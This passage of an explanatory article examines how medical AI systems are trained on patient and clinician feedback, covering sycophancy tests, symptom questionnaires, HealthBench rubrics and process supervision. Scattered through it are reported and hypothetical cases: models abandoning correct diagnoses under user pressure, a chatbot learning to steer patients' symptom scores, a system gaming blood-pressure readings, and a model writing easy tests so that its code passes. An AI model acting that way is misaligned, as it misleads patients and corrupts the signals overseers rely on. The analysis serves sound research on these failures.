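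*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of attempts that chose each option. A model that always gives the same answer has *H* = 0, and one that splits evenly between two answers has *H* = 1. The researchers then let the model choose an answer, suggested a different one that was always wrong, and recorded whether it switched.

On difficult diagnosis questions, seven models switched their answers 39.6% of the time on average when their earlier answers had varied, and 29.0% when those answers had always been the same. For treatment questions, the figures were 35.1% and 24.5%. Uncertainty clearly contributes, but excluding every uncertain case lowers the average rate for diagnosis only from 31.3% to 29.0%, so this kind of uncertainty explains little of the yielding in these tests. GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of the medical tests described here, switched on 16.6% of the diagnosis questions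 it had answered consistently. That rate may not hold for the newer models OpenAI has since released.

Guo and colleagues call switching at *H* = 0 pure sycophancy and attribute it to preference training. They tested only finished models, so their experiment supports the label better than it supports the cause. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining made models much more certain of their answers without a matching gain in accuracy, so a model may repeat a wrong diagnosis 100 times and be right to abandon it.

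Yao and colleagues measured certainty differently, by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to its own answer and to the one the user suggests. The model's lead is

log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer),

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose that one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and the suggested one 0.05, a lead of 2.9, while another gives them 0.50 and 0.30, a lead of 0.5. A push of 2 makes the second model switch and leaves the first unmoved, although the suggestion influenced both equally. A low rate of switching can therefore mean that a model ignores bad suggestions, or merely that it is hard to budge.

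When a user responded to a correct answer by naming a wrong alternative, the released versions of OLMo 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of even their most confident answers, so doubt cannot explain these reversals. Qwen 2.5 behaved more like a careful adviser, giving up most of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones.

Nearly all these tests use patients who are wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Real patients are sometimes right, for example about an allergy missing from their record or a symptom the chatbot has misread. A useful test would include them and give credit for changing a wrong answer as well as for keeping a right one. A team can measure how approval training has affected its own system by running that test on the same model before and after adding patients' ratings to the reward, and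 comparing answers about which the model was similarly certain.

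## Training on patients' reports of symptoms and function

Patients know whether they are in pain, exhausted or unable to climb the stairs, even though they usually can't tell whether a chatbot's advice was correct. Treatment for chronic pain, depression and many other conditions is supposed to change those experiences. If a patient's scan improves while the pain stays the same, the treatment has not yet achieved much. When the goal is to improve how people feel or function, patient-reported outcomes therefore measure that goal more directly than any other signal.

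Clinicians fail to detect symptoms up to half the time in people being treated for advanced cancer, according to *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring* (Basch, Deal and colleagues, 2017). The oncologist Ethan Basch adds, in UNC School of Medicine's *Electronic reporting of symptoms by cancer patients can improve quality of life*, that symptoms can worsen between appointments without the care team knowing. A system trained only on clinicians' notes would treat many of those symptoms as absent.

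### How a questionnaire becomes a score

Developers of a symptom questionnaire usually begin with patients' descriptions of their problem. They draft questions, drop the ones people misunderstand, and try the rest on new patients. They then check that the answers are consistent, that the score agrees with other signs of the same problem, and that it changes when patients get better or worse.

The Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, a standard instrument for back pain, has 24 yes/no items about everyday activities. The score is the number of items that the patient says apply, from 0 to 24, so a lower score is better. *Effectiveness, acceptability and feasibility of an Internet-delivered cognitive behavioral pain management program*, a Canadian study of online therapy, used a version that replaces "back pain" with "pain" to cover other conditions, and treated scores of 14 or more as clinically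 serious. Its researchers measured the consistency of the answers with Cronbach's alpha:

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score),

where *k* is the number of items. Alpha is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if every item gives the same answer. It ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 in the Canadian study, which is high. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but not that they measure disability, which is why developers also compare the score with other evidence.

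A score also needs a *minimal clinically important difference*, the smallest change that matters to patients. Researchers often estimate it by asking patients separately whether they feel better, then measuring how much the score changed among those who felt slightly better. Pain trials commonly use a 30% improvement, as did the online therapy study described in I.M. Matters' *Online CBT improved high-impact chronic pain* (2025).

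This threshold is useful for reporting results but makes a poor reward. On the Roland Morris questionnaire, a patient who starts at 20 must change six answers to improve by 30%, while one who starts at 5 must change only two. A system rewarded for each patient who crosses the threshold could do best by focusing on people with mild disability. It would also get no reward for taking someone from 20 to 15, even though that change could mean they go out instead of staying in bed. Training on the change in score avoids both problems.

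### Pain that the radiologists' grade missed

Patients' reports can also teach a system something that clinicians do not know. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues of knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint deteriorates. Black patients in the US report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists judge the damage on their X-rays to be equally severe. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or radiologists' standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, may miss some painful damage. Researchers developed this 0-to-4 scale decades ago in white British populations.

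Pierson and colleagues used X-rays and questionnaires from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network on data from 2,877 of them to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. The pain score ran from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. To help the network learn, they also trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, including the grade, but they chose the final version by its accuracy on pain.

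They tested the network on the remaining 1,295 people. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients', about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers then compared Black patients with other patients whose knees had the same severity, to see how much of this gap remained. They measured severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

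| Gap in pain score | Before adjustment | Same radiologists' grade | Same network prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), and the network's prediction for 43% (33% to 56%).

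A network trained on the grade could not have found this. Suppose an X-ray shows some damage *G* that the grading rules count and some damage *U* that they ignore, and that both hurt:

pain = *aG* + *cU* + causes outside the knee.

The grade depends only on *G*, so using *U* would not help a network predict the grade and would usually increase its error. At best, the network would reproduce the grade exactly, and adjusting for its prediction would leave the same gap of 9.7 points. A network trained to predict pain can reduce its error by detecting both kinds of damage. If *U* is more common in Black patients' knees, the pain-trained network's prediction will explain more of the gap.

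Pierson and colleagues' checks fit this account. The same type of network, trained to predict the grade, reproduced most of the grade's variation (an R² of 0.87). When the researchers sorted the pain network's predictions into five levels to match the grade, the two agreed on only 49% of knees. The grade added no detectable information about pain beyond the pain network's prediction. In the slides *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan, one of the study's researchers, calls training on the grade "automation" and training on pain "discovery". He contrasts the pain label with the cost label that hid Black patients' illness. In both cases, the choice of label determined whether the algorithm widened or narrowed a racial gap.

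The study's weak point is that the network might have recognised something other than damage. Its X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public research collection. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays your knees show if you drink beer* describes networks trained on the same collection to "predict", with surprising accuracy, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), another network correctly identified which clinic took the X-ray in more than 95% of cases. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites evidence that networks can recognise a patient's race from medical scans. If the pain network had partly learned to recognise race, adjusting for its prediction would shrink the racial gap even if the knees were no different.

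Pierson and colleagues anticipated this objection and showed that the network still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income and education, so it had learned more than group membership. Race could still be the source of some of the 43%. For another purpose, they also trained a network without any Black patients, which provides a better test. This network had almost no opportunity to learn that Black patients report more pain, but it still accounted for roughly 20% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The difference between the networks could come from damage that is more common in Black patients' knees, from the network recognising race, or from both.

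The researchers also trained networks on four of the collection's five sites and tested them on the fifth. On average, the networks accounted for 31% of the racial gap at the held-out site, compared with 7% for the grade. But *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review of related models, points out that the sites share the same protocols, so a held-out site is not truly independent. Models in that review consistently performed worse on outside data.

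Some of the unexplained pain is probably in the knee. Jure Leskovec, another of the study's researchers, goes further than the evidence supports when he concludes in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that the pain "is, in fact, in the knee". More than half of the racial gap in pain remained after adjustment, and the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. Grote and Keeling add that the study does not causally explain what the network detected.

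The prediction could still affect treatment. Surgeons are more likely to replace knees with higher grades. When Pierson and colleagues used the network's prediction instead of the grade in a simulated rule for surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify rose from 11% to 22%. The simulation does not show whether those extra patients would benefit from an operation. Finding out would require recording their pain after treatment. A system would also need that kind of data to recommend treatment rather than only predict pain.

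### Learning from daily phone calls

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, ran the best-known trial of a system that learns from patients' reports in this way. Cognitive behavioural therapy helps people with chronic pain change habits and thoughts that make it worse, but a standard course takes ten weekly sessions and therapists are scarce. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) designed a reinforcement learning system to decide how much therapist time each patient needed.

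Patients answered an automated phone call every day, and each week the system used their answers to recommend a full telephone session, a 15-minute session or a recorded message from the therapist. It learned from each patient's progress and from other patients with similar progress. Its choices were partly random, which let it keep comparing the options.

The 2016 plan based the reward on step counts rather than pain scores. Patients wore pedometers and reported their step counts by phone, and the system was to learn which kind of session raised them. It also used patients' answers about their functioning and their practice of therapy skills to choose sessions, but not as reward. Piette and colleagues preferred step counts because people make random errors when they report their own activity and tend to give the answer that sounds best. The main outcome, the Roland Morris questionnaire,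 was separate from the reward, so the trial could test whether a system trained on one measure improved another.

The trial randomised 278 patients with chronic back pain, and Neuroscience News carried its results in 2022.

| Result | AI-supported therapy | Standard telephone therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% |
| Disability at least 30% better at six months | 37% | 19% |
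| Pain intensity at least 30% better at six months | 29% | 17% |

On average, disability scores in the AI group were 0.72 points lower at three months (95% confidence interval 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) and 1.24 points lower at six months (2.48 lower to no difference). The trial was designed to show that the AI programme was not meaningfully worse than standard therapy, and it did so at both times, with the programme using less than half the therapist time. Whether the programme was better is less certain, because the average differences were small and the six-month interval only just reaches zero.

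The trial tested a whole programme, so it can't show how much the learning algorithm contributed. Patients in the AI group also received daily calls and had shorter sessions that were easier to fit into a week. A third group with the same calls and session types, but with a simple rule for choosing the session type, would have separated these effects. A later VA trial suggests that the format may matter. ReachMD's *Self-Directed CBT-CP Outperformed Clinician-Delivered CBT in VHA Trial* (2026) reports that patients in a self-directed programme had less interference from pain at four, six and twelve months than patients who saw a clinician, and completed more of their expected sessions.

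*Artificial Intelligence-Based Physical Therapy Interventions for Non-Specific Low Back Pain* reviewed five other randomised trials of AI for back pain. It found modest improvements that were often below the smallest important change, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. The VA trial is therefore good evidence that a system can use patients' reports to ration therapists' time without harming patients, but weaker evidence that such a system improves patients' condition.

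### Rewarding exercise instead of symptoms

A developer can also collect symptom scores and deliberately leave them out of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that does this for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The app sets pelvic floor exercises and schedules for drinking and urinating. Its reward rises when patients complete their tasks and keep to the programme, and falls when the app changes the plan abruptly or approaches a safety limit, for example by prompting a patient to urinate too often.

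Fan and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. Leakage responds to exercise only after a delay, the response varies widely between patients, and a system that adjusts the plan every few days would have little reliable information about whether its last change had worked. They judged that rewarding behaviour would be safer and more stable, and kept symptom scores for evaluating the app afterwards. But patients' symptom reports may still have influenced the reward, because they say that in practice its penalties fall when leakage improves and rise when it does not.

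Sixteen men used the app for three months. Their median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, and their median score on a 21-point incontinence questionnaire fell from 14 to 9. Median leakage in an hour-long test with a weighed pad, which doesn't rely on the men's reports, also fell, from 8.5 to 3.5 grams. However, the study had no control group, and 11 of the 16 men were within three months of surgery, when many would be recovering anyway.

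Rewarding completion is also subject to Goodhart's law. Exercise helps only if it is demanding enough, but patients are more likely to finish an easy programme. A system that learned this could set five minutes of exercise a day, achieve almost perfect completion and leave patients still leaking. The symptom scores that Fan and colleagues held back would reveal this failure only if someone compared them with another group's scores.

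The best choice depends largely on how quickly symptoms respond. If a change in treatment affects pain or sleep within days, a system can learn from the symptom directly. If the effect takes months, developers can reward the behaviour in the meantime and use the symptom score as a check, or they can give weight to both early and late results. In preliminary work on arm recovery, Liew, Cotton and colleagues (2025) weighted short-term and long-term outcomes equally (*Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation*).

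### Symptom monitoring and survival in cancer

If patients' reports contain information that clinicians lack, acting on them should improve health. Two large trials tested this without AI. In both, patients with metastatic cancer regularly answered questions about their symptoms online, and the system alerted their care team when they reported a severe or worsening symptom.

The first trial randomised 766 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to *Remote Oncology Care*, a review of this kind of monitoring, quality of life improved in 34% of monitored patients and 18% of the others, and fewer monitored patients visited an emergency department (34% against 41%). Basch and colleagues later found that monitored patients lived for a median of 31.2 months and the others for 26.0 (hazard ratio for death 0.83, 0.70 to 0.99). Nurses responded to 77% of the alerts,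 for example by prescribing medicine or changing the chemotherapy dose, and monitored patients stayed on chemotherapy for almost two months longer than the others.

The trial's five-month survival gain would be impressive for a new cancer drug, but the trial took place at one specialist centre, and the researchers had not planned the survival analysis when they designed the trial. *The Effects of Patient-Reported Outcome Screening on the Survival of People with Cancer* (Caminiti, Maglietta and colleagues, 2022) combined six studies and also found signs of a survival benefit.

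The second trial, PRO-TECT, had survival as its main outcome from the start. It assigned 52 community cancer practices to weekly monitoring or usual care and enrolled 1,191 patients. *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results.

| Outcome | Monitoring | Usual care | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
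| Death | – | – | 0.99 (0.83 to 1.17) |
| Median time until physical function worsened | 12.6 months | 8.5 months | 0.73 |
| Median time until symptoms worsened | 12.7 months | 9.9 months | 0.69 |
| Median time until quality of life worsened | 15.6 months | 12.2 months | 0.72 |
| Average emergency visits in a year | 1.02 | 1.30 | – |

Oncology Nursing News (2023) reported, from an earlier presentation, that two-year survival was 42.0% with monitoring and 43.5% without. Acting on patients' reports improved how they felt and functioned, but the survival benefit did not appear in the larger trial. Chance could explain the difference between the two survival results. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined hazard ratio of about 0.91 (0.80 to 1.02), which is consistent with a small benefit or none.

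PRO-TECT is evidence for using symptom reports as a training target when the goal is comfort and function. It also shows that these can improve without patients living longer, so a team that cares about survival needs to measure it separately. Patients in the trial knew whether their practice was monitoring them, which could have influenced their answers about symptoms but is less likely to explain the drop in emergency visits.

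### Missing answers

Patients in PRO-TECT completed 91.5% of their weekly surveys, an unusually high rate that the investigators attributed to staff phoning anyone who had not answered within 72 hours. An app without such staff would probably get far fewer surveys completed, and the patients who stop answering are rarely a random sample. Piette and colleagues observed that the least feedback comes from patients who are likely to miss appointments, who may be the ones who most need a change in treatment.

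Training can make this worse, because a system can raise its average score when the patients it doesn't help stop replying. In an invented example, two programmes each treat 100 people, and everyone who improves gains 4 points. The gentle programme helps 60 people, and all 100 return their questionnaires, so the average improvement is 2.4. The harsh programme helps only 50, but 40 of the people it doesn't help give up and never reply. Among the 60 who do reply, the average improvement is 200/60, or 3.3. A system trained on returned questionnaires would learn to recommend the harsh programme.

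Counting every missing answer as no improvement would correct this example, giving averages of 2.4 and 2.0. But it would underrate a programme whose patients stopped replying because they had recovered. Phoning a random sample of the people who dropped out would show how often recovery was the reason. In simulations before the VA trial, Piette and colleagues had their system move patients with missing step counts more slowly towards sessions with less therapist contact, so that missing data did not count as recovery.

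### Expectation and shifting scales

Patients who expect a treatment to work often report improvement whether or not it does anything. Some do feel less pain, which is a benefit, while others report improvement out of politeness or hope. This effect matters for training mainly when it differs between recommendations. If every patient reports one point less pain because they are using a new app, all recommendations gain equally and the system learns nothing false. But if one recommendation sounds more impressive than another, the resulting difference in reports will look like a medical benefit.

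Blinding can remove much of this difference. *Combining Procedural and Behavioral Treatments for Chronic Low Back Pain*, a small pilot study, compared a procedure that disables pain-carrying nerves with a simulated version, so that both groups would have similar expectations. Patients who had the real procedure reported about one point less pain and were more satisfied, but their step counts were about 6,000 a day lower. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence about the procedure, but they illustrate how a treatment can look better in patients' reports and worse in their behaviour.

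People can also change what they mean by a number, which researchers call *response shift*. A woman might rate her back pain 7 out of 10 when it begins. After a year of living with it, or after a kidney stone that hurt far more, she might call the same pain a 5. Both ratings are honest, and adapting to an illness can be valuable in itself, but a system trained on them would credit the two-point drop to whatever it had recommended in the meantime.

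Questions about specific activities are probably less vulnerable to this than a scale from 0 to 10, because whether someone can put on their own socks depends less on their standards. Researchers can also ask patients at the end to rate how they were at the beginning, and compare the answer with the original score. But Piette and colleagues warn that people's current mood and recent experiences affect their memories of symptoms. Following a comparison group over the same period is more reliable, as long as both groups adapt at a similar rate.

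### A chatbot that asks how you feel

Symptom scores are harder to influence than star ratings because patients are rating their symptoms rather than the advice. But a chatbot that talks with a patient daily and also collects the score could still influence it, for example by mentioning the patient's good days just before asking about pain, or by responding to a 5 with "So a bit better than last week, perhaps a 4?" For a patient who started at 7, a 5 is an improvement of 29% and a 4 is 43%, so one suggestion could turn a failure into a success under the 30% rule. If such phrases happened to come before better scores, reinforcement learning would make them more common without anyone programming this, as it did with the manipulative replies in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

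The patient's relationship with the chatbot makes the effect hard to detect. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which university students who used a conversational AI for 12 weeks had lower anxiety scores than students in group therapy. Those who felt a stronger bond with the AI used it more, and through that use had better symptom scores. The bond could help people recover, as a bond with a therapist may well do, but it could also make them reluctant to report that they feel no better, and questionnaire scores alone can't distinguish the two.

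The most direct protection is to collect patients' answers independently of the chatbot. A separate service should send a questionnaire with fixed wording, and patients should know that the chatbot will not see their individual answers. The training process can still use the scores, as long as the chatbot cannot discuss them with the patient or change how the questions are asked. Staff who collect answers by phone should not know which recommendation the patient received.

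Asking patients about their symptoms later reduces the effect of persuasion that wears off. A reassuring conversation may lower a pain score that evening but is less likely to lower it three months later. In the VA trial, for example, the six-month questionnaire came well after the ten weeks of therapy had ended. But with a longer delay, more patients drop out, and other treatments and natural recovery have more time to affect the score. Waiting also doesn't protect against a lasting false belief, such as a patient's conviction that breathlessness is only anxiety.

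A trial can blind patients to which version of a chatbot they are using, though not to the fact that it is a chatbot. To test whether training has improved its system, a team could randomly assign patients to the version from before training or the one from after, using the same app and name for both. Patients in both groups would then start with similar expectations.

The team can also measure how far the chatbot influences the answers. The chatbot could ask a random half of patients about their symptoms while the separate service asks the other half the same questions. If patients questioned by the chatbot report less pain, and the difference grows with each round of training, the chatbot is learning to change the answers. Even if the two halves give similar answers, the chatbot could have changed what patients in both believe about their symptoms, so the team should also check something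 that depends less on belief, such as step counts uploaded directly from a device.

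## Training on clinicians' approval

A doctor can judge a recommendation before the patient follows it, while a symptom score comes only after treatment. Hospitals also have years of doctors' decisions on file. Developers either train a model to copy past prescriptions or score its output by whether doctors accept its suggestions, how they rank pairs of answers, or how they grade answers against written criteria.

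### From a doctor's judgement to a reward

Copying is the cheapest method. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, used records of 13,762 intensive-care patients with coronary heart disease. For each day of treatment, their model reads the patient's diagnoses and measurements and gives each of 500 drugs a probability. The imitation part of the loss adds −log *p* for every drug that the doctor prescribed that day. The model therefore loses most when it gives a prescribed drug a very low probability. The full loss also includes an estimate of survival:

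*L* = ε *L*(outcome) + (1 − ε) *L*(imitation).

The system only copies doctors when ε is 0 and learns only from outcomes when ε is 1. Guo and colleagues wanted to combine the two because a system that only copies doctors also learns their mistakes, while one trained only on outcomes may recommend something obviously different from what any doctor would prescribe.

A system in use can learn from whether doctors accept its suggestions. The software records 1 when a doctor signs the suggested order and 0 when the doctor changes or dismisses it. Collecting this data costs almost nothing, but training on it rewards the system for guessing what the doctor was about to do anyway. Suppose doctors' own plans are right for 90 patients in 100. A system that always suggests the doctor's own plan has a 100% acceptance rate but helps nobody. A system that always suggests the right treatment agrees with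 the doctor 90 times, and if doctors accept four of its ten corrections, its acceptance rate is 94%. Training on acceptance would favour the first system, even though the second helped four patients.

In ranking, as in ordinary RLHF, clinicians choose the better of two answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The result depends on what the clinicians are asked. Kaul and Khurshid point out that researchers evaluating medical models have asked clinicians which answer better reflects the consensus of the scientific and clinical community. A model trained on replies to that question would learn what doctors think other doctors believe. A ranking also doesn't record why a clinician preferred an answer, which might be because of a correct dose or a confident tone.

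Clinicians can use a rubric to record their reasons for approving or rejecting an answer. They list criteria for a question and give each one points, and a grading model checks which criteria an answer meets. Most recent work on clinicians' approval of chatbot answers uses some version of this method, and much of it builds on one test.

### How HealthBench grades an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to evaluate chatbots in conversations about health. It has 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. *Medmarks* (2026), which includes HealthBench in a larger suite of medical tests, explains that a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from common health searches on Google.

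The grading has four steps.

1. The model under test reads a conversation and writes the next reply.
2. A grading model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, checks the reply against each criterion separately and marks it as met or not met.
3. The software adds up the points for the criteria that the reply met, including negative points for faults, and divides by the highest total available.
4. It averages the scores across conversations, and raises the average to 0 if it is negative.

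*HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' guide to a version of the benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, gives an illustrative example. A woman with type 2 diabetes tells the chatbot that her doctor wants her to start insulin, but that she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safe monitoring | 7 |
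| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting her clinician about dosing | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Explains in overly technical terms | −2 |

A reply that does the first four things and avoids the two faults scores 22/22, or 1. If it ignores her fear of needles, it scores 16/22, or 0.73. If it does all four things but also invents a clinical detail, it scores 14/22, or 0.64. By assigning the points, the physicians therefore decide how much an invented fact matters compared with an omission, and a model trained on the score would learn the same relative weights.

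In HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions. The best models at release scored no more than 32% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations. Several physicians validated the 34 criteria in HealthBench Consensus, which cover critical behaviour such as sending a patient to emergency care.

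Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench. When they could start from the replies of OpenAI's April 2025 models, they scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49). The physicians may have left out information that patients would have found useful. Doctors also tend to write briefly, which would lower their scores on a test with so many criteria for completeness. Either way, doctors write different answers from the ones they reward, so a chatbot trained on their rubrics will differ from one trained on their replies.

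Scores also depend on the grader. Inspect Evals used a smaller grading model, GPT-4o-mini, on 250 of the hard conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper, and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.180, compared with 0.08. The sample and settings may explain some of the difference, but the standard errors were below 0.02, so the more lenient grader probably explains much of it.

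In 2026 OpenAI followed with HealthBench Professional, which tests models on real chats that medical professionals started. Kaul and Khurshid describe 525 conversations with sample answers and 1,135 criteria from clinicians, or about two criteria per conversation, compared with almost ten in the original HealthBench.

### Medical models trained on rubrics

HealthBench was built as a test, but its criteria are public, and research teams soon began to train on them. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model, on the easier conversations. The model graded its own answers against the physicians' criteria, and after training it outscored OpenAI's o3 on HealthBench Hard. *MetaRubric* (2026) also kept the hard conversations for testing and trained on the rest. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual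 Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained smaller Qwen3 models on a random 4,000 of the conversations and tested them on the other 1,000.

The same group of physicians wrote the criteria for both training and testing, so the test isn't independent of the training, even though keeping the test conversations separate stops a model from memorising them. A higher score shows that the model has learned what these physicians ask for, which may include their habits as well as their knowledge.

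Writing a new rubric for every question is expensive. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) replaces question-specific rubrics with a reusable set of general criteria, and reports that models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on rubrics people wrote for each question. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) also used rubric rewards to train its model, Shanzhi-M1, and used HealthBench only for testing.

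*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a larger effort by the Chinese company Baichuan to train a model that interviews patients and gives health advice. A language model judges each answer against criteria weighted from −10 to 10. The reward is

(points earned − sum of all negative weights) / (sum of all weights, ignoring signs),

which always lies between 0 and 1. In the insulin example, a perfect reply earns (22 + 10)/32 = 1 and a reply with an invented detail earns (14 + 10)/32 = 0.75. A blank reply earns 10/32, or 0.31, because it avoids both faults. That does no harm in itself, since reinforcement learning compares answers to the same question and every answer starts from the same 0.31.

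Baichuan-M3 scored 44.4 out of 100 on HealthBench Hard. Baichuan also built a test, ScanBench, with 303 cases in which a model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. The model scored 74.9 on the questioning stage, 12.4 points above GPT-5.2 and more than 20 points above experienced hospital doctors. On questions that screen for dangerous conditions, it scored 75.8 and the doctors scored 40.1. The test counts how many items the interviewer covers on a checklist of about 29, so it favours a system that can ask about everything over a doctor who is used to having limited time with each patient. These results are good evidence that rubric training can make a model thorough.

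### What clinicians can judge

A doctor who reads a patient's conversation with the system can recognize errors that the patient can't, such as an unnecessary antibiotic for a viral cough, a missed warning sign, a dangerous combination of drugs or a dose ten times too high. Clinicians can catch these errors before any patient takes the advice, so the system can make thousands of mistakes in training without hurting anyone, whereas measured outcomes reveal a fatal error only after someone has died.

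Clinicians are the best available judges of some qualities in a chatbot's responses. No laboratory test shows whether it broke bad news kindly, respected a patient's wish to stop treatment or explained a risk in words that a frightened person could follow. Kaul and Khurshid, who otherwise criticize approval as a target, accept that people are the ultimate arbiters of empathy, social norms and ethics. Patients could judge some of these qualities too, but the earlier evidence on sycophancy shows that they also reward agreement.

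### Supervising the steps of a decision

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have a separate argument for approval. In the 2022 essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued that training systems on reasoning steps that people can understand and check is safer than training them on final results alone. Rewarding a system only for results rewards any plan that produces them, including plans its overseers would reject if they understood them.

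Suppose a system manages blood pressure and earns a reward when the next reading is below 140. It chooses the drug dose and schedules the reading. If readings tend to be lower after a long rest, the system can learn to book appointments with a long wait beforehand. This lowers the reading without changing the patient's blood pressure during the rest of the day. Under process supervision, a doctor would judge each choice when the system made it, and the later reading would earn no reward. The doctor would see no medical reason for the long wait and would not approve it.

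In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the choice at step *t* to maximise the sum of all later rewards,

*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*).

MONA trains it to maximise only

*r*(*t*) + approval(*t*),

where the approval includes the overseer's own forecast of how useful the step will be later. The system can still make long-term plans, but only if the overseer sees their value. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, and it earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA avoided this because easy tests earned no approval when the model wrote them, and it received no credit for the pass that followed.

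Part of Baichuan-M3's training works in a similar way, although its developers were mainly trying to assign credit more accurately. They split a consultation into four stages: asking questions, listing possible diagnoses, ordering tests and making the diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward. They also found that a model rewarded for a whole conversation asked redundant questions to cover more of the checklist, so they penalised individual exchanges. If *R* is the score of the whole conversation and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks with the seriousness of the fault, the training signal for an exchange is

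(γ*R* − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where the group is a set of attempts at the same consultation.

If a conversation scores 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a faultless exchange in it has a signal of +2. An exchange that repeats a question might have γ = 0.1 and a signal of −5.2, so the model quickly learns to stop repeating itself. A stiffly worded exchange with γ = 0.9 still has a signal of +1.2. Later in training, when the group averages 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same exchange has a signal of −3, and the model learns to fix the stiff wording too. This is only partly process supervision, because each exchange's signal still depends on the score of the whole conversation.

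The argument for supervising steps is strong when the overseer can recognise a good step. It is weaker in medicine than in programming because doctors often don't know which treatment will work for a given patient. If a system is rewarded only for plans its overseers understand, it gains nothing by proposing a better treatment that they don't understand. The knee study by Pierson and colleagues is an example, since radiologists could hardly have approved a prediction based on damage that their scale doesn't measure. Supervising steps also doesn't stop a system from using a persuasive explanation to win approval for a single step.

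### Agreement and accuracy

Kaul and Khurshid object that a system trained on approval can only learn what doctors already believe. Doctors never see how the same patient would have done on another treatment, so even long experience is a limited guide to which treatment works. A developer who treats doctors' opinions as the correct answer also cannot tell when the system's recommendations are better than theirs.

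To check the model that grades answers in HealthBench, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. But 91.2% of the judgements concern answers that only two physicians labelled, and two are too few to establish a consensus.

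Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was factually accurate.

| The two clinicians | GPT-4.1: accurate | GPT-4.1: not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both said accurate | 3,175 | 221 |
| Disagreed | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both said not accurate | 246 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 and both clinicians agreed in 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. Assuming they were right in all of these, GPT-4.1's accuracy would be 66.2% if it was wrong in every other case and 100% if it was right in all of them. The clinicians' accuracy would be about 88% in the first scenario and 78.5% in the second. The data fit both scenarios equally well. GPT-4.1's accuracy could even be below 66.2%, because all three could have accepted the same plausible falsehood.

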